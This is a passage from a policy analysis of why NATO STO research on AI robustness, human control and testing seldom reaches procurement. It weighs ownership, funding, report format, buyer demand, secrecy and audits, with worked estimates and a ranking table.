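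NATO's remedies have nevertheless concentrated on speed. UK Defence Journal's *NATO says 24 month rapid tech adoption target is achievable* reports an official saying that allies could meet the 24-month limit in the Rapid Adoption Action Plan. In June 2026 NCIA and NATO's support agency brought procurement experts together under the theme "acquisition at the speed of relevance" (NCIA, *Allied procurement leaders convene at the inaugural NATO Allied Innovation Procurement Forum*, 2026). Faster buying should get more products to the forces, but there is little reason to expect it to put research on robustness into use unless somebody prepares that research for buyers.

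### Finished specifications and permanent sponsors

The cases that got furthest towards deployment had an advantage because their findings were in a form others could use directly and someone in a long-term position promoted them.

| Finding | Ready to use? | Lasting sponsor? | Highest known uptake level |
|---|---|---|---|
| JANUS underwater signal | Yes | Yes, the STO's maritime centre | 3 |
| Four properties of good training data | Yes, as a short list | Partly, since one author worked at Dstl | 2, but not an STO finding |
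| Ship infrared signatures (SET-269) | Nearly, as a draft recommendation | No, a temporary group | 0 |
| Methods of human control (HFM-330) | No | No, a temporary group | 0 |
| *Robustness of Artificial Intelligence for Hybrid Warfare* | No | None known | 0 |

Five cases are too few to separate the effects of the two advantages, particularly as none is an unfinished finding with a strong sponsor. SET-269 comes closest. Its members had drafted most of a recommendation, but there is no record that NATO issued it or that a navy used it. This suggests that a usable format is not enough, though the draft may still be waiting for a committee.

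There is separate evidence that nobody owned the step between research and requirements. In 2016 the auditors looked at the origins of 70 capability packages:

- 37% came from military concepts, policies or standards, or had no other traceable source.
- 22% followed changes to NATO's command structure or its membership.
- 20% came from political or strategic guidance.
- 17% came from an earlier defence planning review.
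- 4% came from operations.

Research was not a category, though a study could still have contributed indirectly by first shaping a concept or a standard. However, NATO has no public standard for trustworthy AI that could provide this link.

Allied Command Transformation, which wrote the requirements, was also short of specialists. The auditors found that it relied on NCIA to describe what NATO needed from its information systems, although NCIA would then deliver those systems. NATO's resource board agreed that this was poor governance and recommended hiring independent companies or consultants instead. It did not mention the STO, whose network included many people who studied such systems. The command also defines requirements for air bases and ports, so it could hardly employ an expert on every subject, which is a good reason for it to have a standing arrangement with a research network.

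Borsboom's group wanted three separate authorities, one each for the requirement, delivery and use. This would have made it clearer who was to blame for a late system, but nobody would have had the job of reading an STO report and deciding whether it should become a requirement, which has to happen before any of the three can act on it.

Money is a related problem. Suppose that turning the fog study into a shared acceptance test would cost €2 million and save each of the 32 allies €200,000 in test development. The test would be well worth making, because the total saving would be €6.4 million, but no ally would spend €2 million to save €200,000. Split equally, the cost would be €62,500 per ally. Common funding could spread the cost, but a committee might decide that the test did not qualify because several allies could easily afford €2 million on their own, which would mean it was not beyond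 national means.

Outside critics also describe a fragmented alliance. Horan, Romansky and Ellison (2025), in *Securing the Digital Backbone*, blamed outdated systems, divided institutions and cultural resistance for NATO's difficulty in connecting its members' command systems. Microsoft, which sells such technology, helped pay for their work. They studied interoperability, not assurance, so their findings support the ownership explanation only indirectly. They also found that sensitivities about data, classification and national control of procurement often hinder common technology. The same sensitivities would make it harder for allies to pool the images that a shared test needs.

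### Changing software, closed models and silent buyers

#### Research takes years

A finding about one version of a model goes out of date when the supplier replaces that version. Test methods and data last longer, as the MSTAR radar images have. Rapid change in commercial software is therefore a good reason for STO groups to produce them, but it does not explain why buyers have ignored those that already exist.

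#### Suppliers keep their models closed

How much a closed model hinders testing depends on the test. To measure performance in fog, testers need only give the detector 200 foggy images and count the vehicles it finds. Deliberate attacks are harder to test, because testers must find which parts of an image affect the score most. If they have the model's internal values, they can work this out for every pixel in one calculation. If the supplier reveals only the score, they can change one pixel at a time and see how the score changes.

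For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that takes 10,001 runs, one for each pixel and one on the original. An attack that repeats the process 100 times needs about a million runs. At 50 runs a second, testers would spend 5.6 hours on each image and 46 days on 200 of them. More efficient searches need far fewer runs, but testers without the model's internal values are still at a disadvantage, and they cannot produce mathematical proofs at all.

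Closed models probably make explainability and verification harder in many purchases, but there is very little public evidence that they have kept a particular finding from being used. If they were the main problem, research should have spread further in systems that NATO's own engineers built. NCIA's laboratories trained their own AI, but there is no public record that those projects used an STO finding either. Contracts can also require access, as the British directive recommends.

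#### The methods are immature

This explanation works well for some subjects. Participants in the STO's own symposium on human control asked for better metrics. Large models generally cannot be formally verified, so a buyer of a language model could not have copied a robustness proof from an STO report.

Immaturity is a poor explanation for the gap in the case of the vehicle detector. Civilian bodies published a standard on formal methods for neural networks in 2023, and anyone can count missed vehicles. If immaturity were the main obstacle, STO findings should have reached image detectors well before language models, but there is no public sign that they did. Buyers of language models can also run simple tests, such as counting unsupported claims, without waiting for a complete theory.

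#### Buyers do not ask

There is direct evidence that procurement does not consistently require the tests. DIANA's criteria do not include them, and British officials have complained that contract terms on AI are inconsistent. When a binding rule makes buyers ask for something, they tend to get it. MSS NATO, for example, has the security accreditation that NATO's networks require.

But this explanation does not account for why buyers do not ask for robustness. Some may not care about it. Others may have no expert on the team and no sample contract clause to copy, since work such as HFM-330's does not supply finished tests.

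Nor would asking necessarily bring STO research into service, because a supplier can meet a testing rule such as Britain's with its own method.

### Secrecy and what the auditors have examined

Military secrecy certainly hides some test plans. A simple calculation shows how many uses of STO findings it could plausibly hide. If each use has a 10% chance of leaving a public trace, and the chances are independent, the probability that *n* uses leave none is:

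0.9ⁿ

| Hidden uses | Chance that none leaves a public trace |
|---|---|
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 29 | 4.7% |

Secrecy could therefore easily conceal five uses, but if there were 29, at least one would probably have become public. The chances of each use becoming public may not be independent, because a single classification rule could hide every use in one country. Secrecy also cannot explain gaps in public documents, such as DIANA's selection criteria.

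Auditors can see more than the public can. The International Board of Auditors for NATO (IBAN) checks the accounts of 22 NATO bodies and may also examine whether they work effectively. According to NATO's *IBAN Annual Activity Report 2024* (2025), IBAN issued one performance audit in 2024, on military exercises. The audit report is classified, but its published questions concern how the two strategic commands plan and manage exercises and track their costs, and none mentions research or AI.

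Earlier audits covered related topics, but not whether projects used research. One in 2015 dealt with delays in investment projects, and in its response NATO (2015) focused on delivery within approved cost, scope and schedule. The 2016 audit measured delays in capability packages but did not review whether the finished systems met their users' needs. The most relevant title is probably NATO's *IBAN Performance Audit Report on the Assessment of Outcomes and Benefits* (2017), about how NATO judges the results of its investments. But a buyer could measure every benefit of a detector without knowing whether an STO method had improved it.

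Other published audits are financial. They include NATO's summary of the 2023 investment audits (2025) and IBAN's *Audit of the NATO Communications and Information Organisation’s (NCIO) Financial Statements* (2025), which covers NCIA's accounts for 2024. Such an audit can establish that NCIA kept proper accounts, but not that its software can detect vehicles in fog. In a dispute over a special report on financial reporting, NATO's resource board refused to return to full international accounting standards. That decision affects what outsiders can learn about NATO's finances but not about test results.

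The auditors have also examined the STO and criticised its maritime centre for committing €3.4 million to ship maintenance in 2023 without a competition or a waiver. No known public audit covers whether anyone uses the STO's results. The board lists six bodies as the most important for performance audits, including NCIA and both strategic commands but not the STO.

The omission probably has more to do with staffing and priorities than with concealment. At the end of 2024, 39% of the board's auditor posts were vacant. The board had scheduled only 12% of complete requests for investment audits within a year, against a target of 90%. Research is a small part of NATO's spending, so an auditor looking for waste would sensibly start elsewhere.

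Auditors are aware of the wider problem. NATO reported that IBAN met representatives of 27 national audit offices in May 2026 to discuss the limits of secrecy, ways to audit classified programmes and the effect of AI on oversight. Its account of the meeting does not mention a plan to audit AI systems or the use of research.

### Advice and trained people

Many researchers would reply that an STO group's main products are good advice and people who have learned something, and that a search for documents misses both because neither leaves much of a written record. For example, if a scientist persuades a project team not to buy a bad detector for the army, the archives will have no file on that detector.

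Work outside AI makes the reply plausible. The STO group HFM-310 studied how people perform in the cold. *Causes and Consequences of Freezing Cold Injuries in the Norwegian Armed Forces*, a study based on soldiers' experiences, says the group's final report linked good performance in the Arctic to a combination of clothing, training, food, drink, sleep and psychological resilience. Most of this cannot be built into a machine. It reaches the field through people, for example when a sergeant makes tired soldiers eat and drink. Researchers in this area also repeatedly test ideas from the laboratory with soldiers in real conditions, so some users learn of the findings before anyone publishes them.

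Good advice still does not spread automatically. The Norwegian study compares the careful preparation of modern Antarctic expeditions with that of Norway's forces, where many conscripts have little experience of the cold. Norway's defence institute is active in NATO research, but this does not ensure that every platoon includes someone with that experience.

Useful research can also be traced in public sources to what troops use. American nutrition researchers and European partners, including scientists from the Norwegian institute FFI, spent years studying what soldiers eat. Their work helped to shape a higher-energy ration that recently replaced an older one for American combat troops, according to DVIDS's *Army Experts Team With European Partners on Arctic Nutrition Research*. This example concerns multinational defence research in general, not a particular STO finding. It shows that years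 of research can reach troops and that armed forces are willing to publicise it. However, a ration is much less secret than a targeting system, and the US Army already had a ration to improve.

Advice that exists only in people's heads has another weakness when purchases take a long time. Suppose that 12 national experts finish an STO study and that a quarter of those still in relevant jobs leave them each year. After three years, about five remain:

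12 × 0.75³ ≈ 5.1

The old procedure took an average of 11 years to carry out a package's projects, and after that long the expected number remaining is 0.5. Some of those who leave will take the knowledge to other useful jobs, and some will have taught their successors. But a project that starts late would be unwise to depend on them, while a written test would still be available.

The reply is therefore a good reason to doubt that the influence is zero, but not evidence that it is large. If trained people were making a big difference, projects with former STO members should have better tests than similar projects without them. Nobody is known to have published such a comparison.

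### How the reasons rank

The ranking below depends on how well each reason explains the cases, which is a different matter from how well anyone has documented it.

| Rank | Reason | Evidence that the problem exists | How well it explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody owns or pays for the next step | Good, though the audits cover only common funding before 2018 | Well, on all four routes |
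| 2 | Findings come as surveys | Good for robustness and human control | Well, but a finished draft can also stall |
| 3 | Buyers do not ask | Good for DIANA, patchy elsewhere | Partly, because many buyers have no ready test to ask for |
| 4 | Methods are immature | Good for language models and human control | Well for those, badly for image detectors |
| 5 | Secrecy hides uptake | Certain | Could hide a few uses, but not account for silent public criteria |
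| 6 | Research is slower than software | Certain | Weakly, because methods and test data last |
| 7 | Common funding is slow | Excellent | Weakly, because it pays for so little |
| 8 | Suppliers keep models closed | Thin | Weakly, because many tests need no access |

Ownership ranks only slightly above format, mainly because an owner could fix the format. A permanent team with a budget could turn a survey into a test in a year or two, while even a perfectly written test may go unused indefinitely if it has no sponsor and no committee notices it. Someone who thinks SET-269 only needs more time could reasonably reverse the order.

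Slow common funding ranks seventh among the explanations, although it is by far the best documented. Auditors have spent years measuring delays, and they had dates to work with. Nobody has publicly measured how often projects use research findings, so the evidence for the highest-ranked explanations comes from a handful of cases and some old audits. NATO may have put so much effort into speed partly because it can measure delay.
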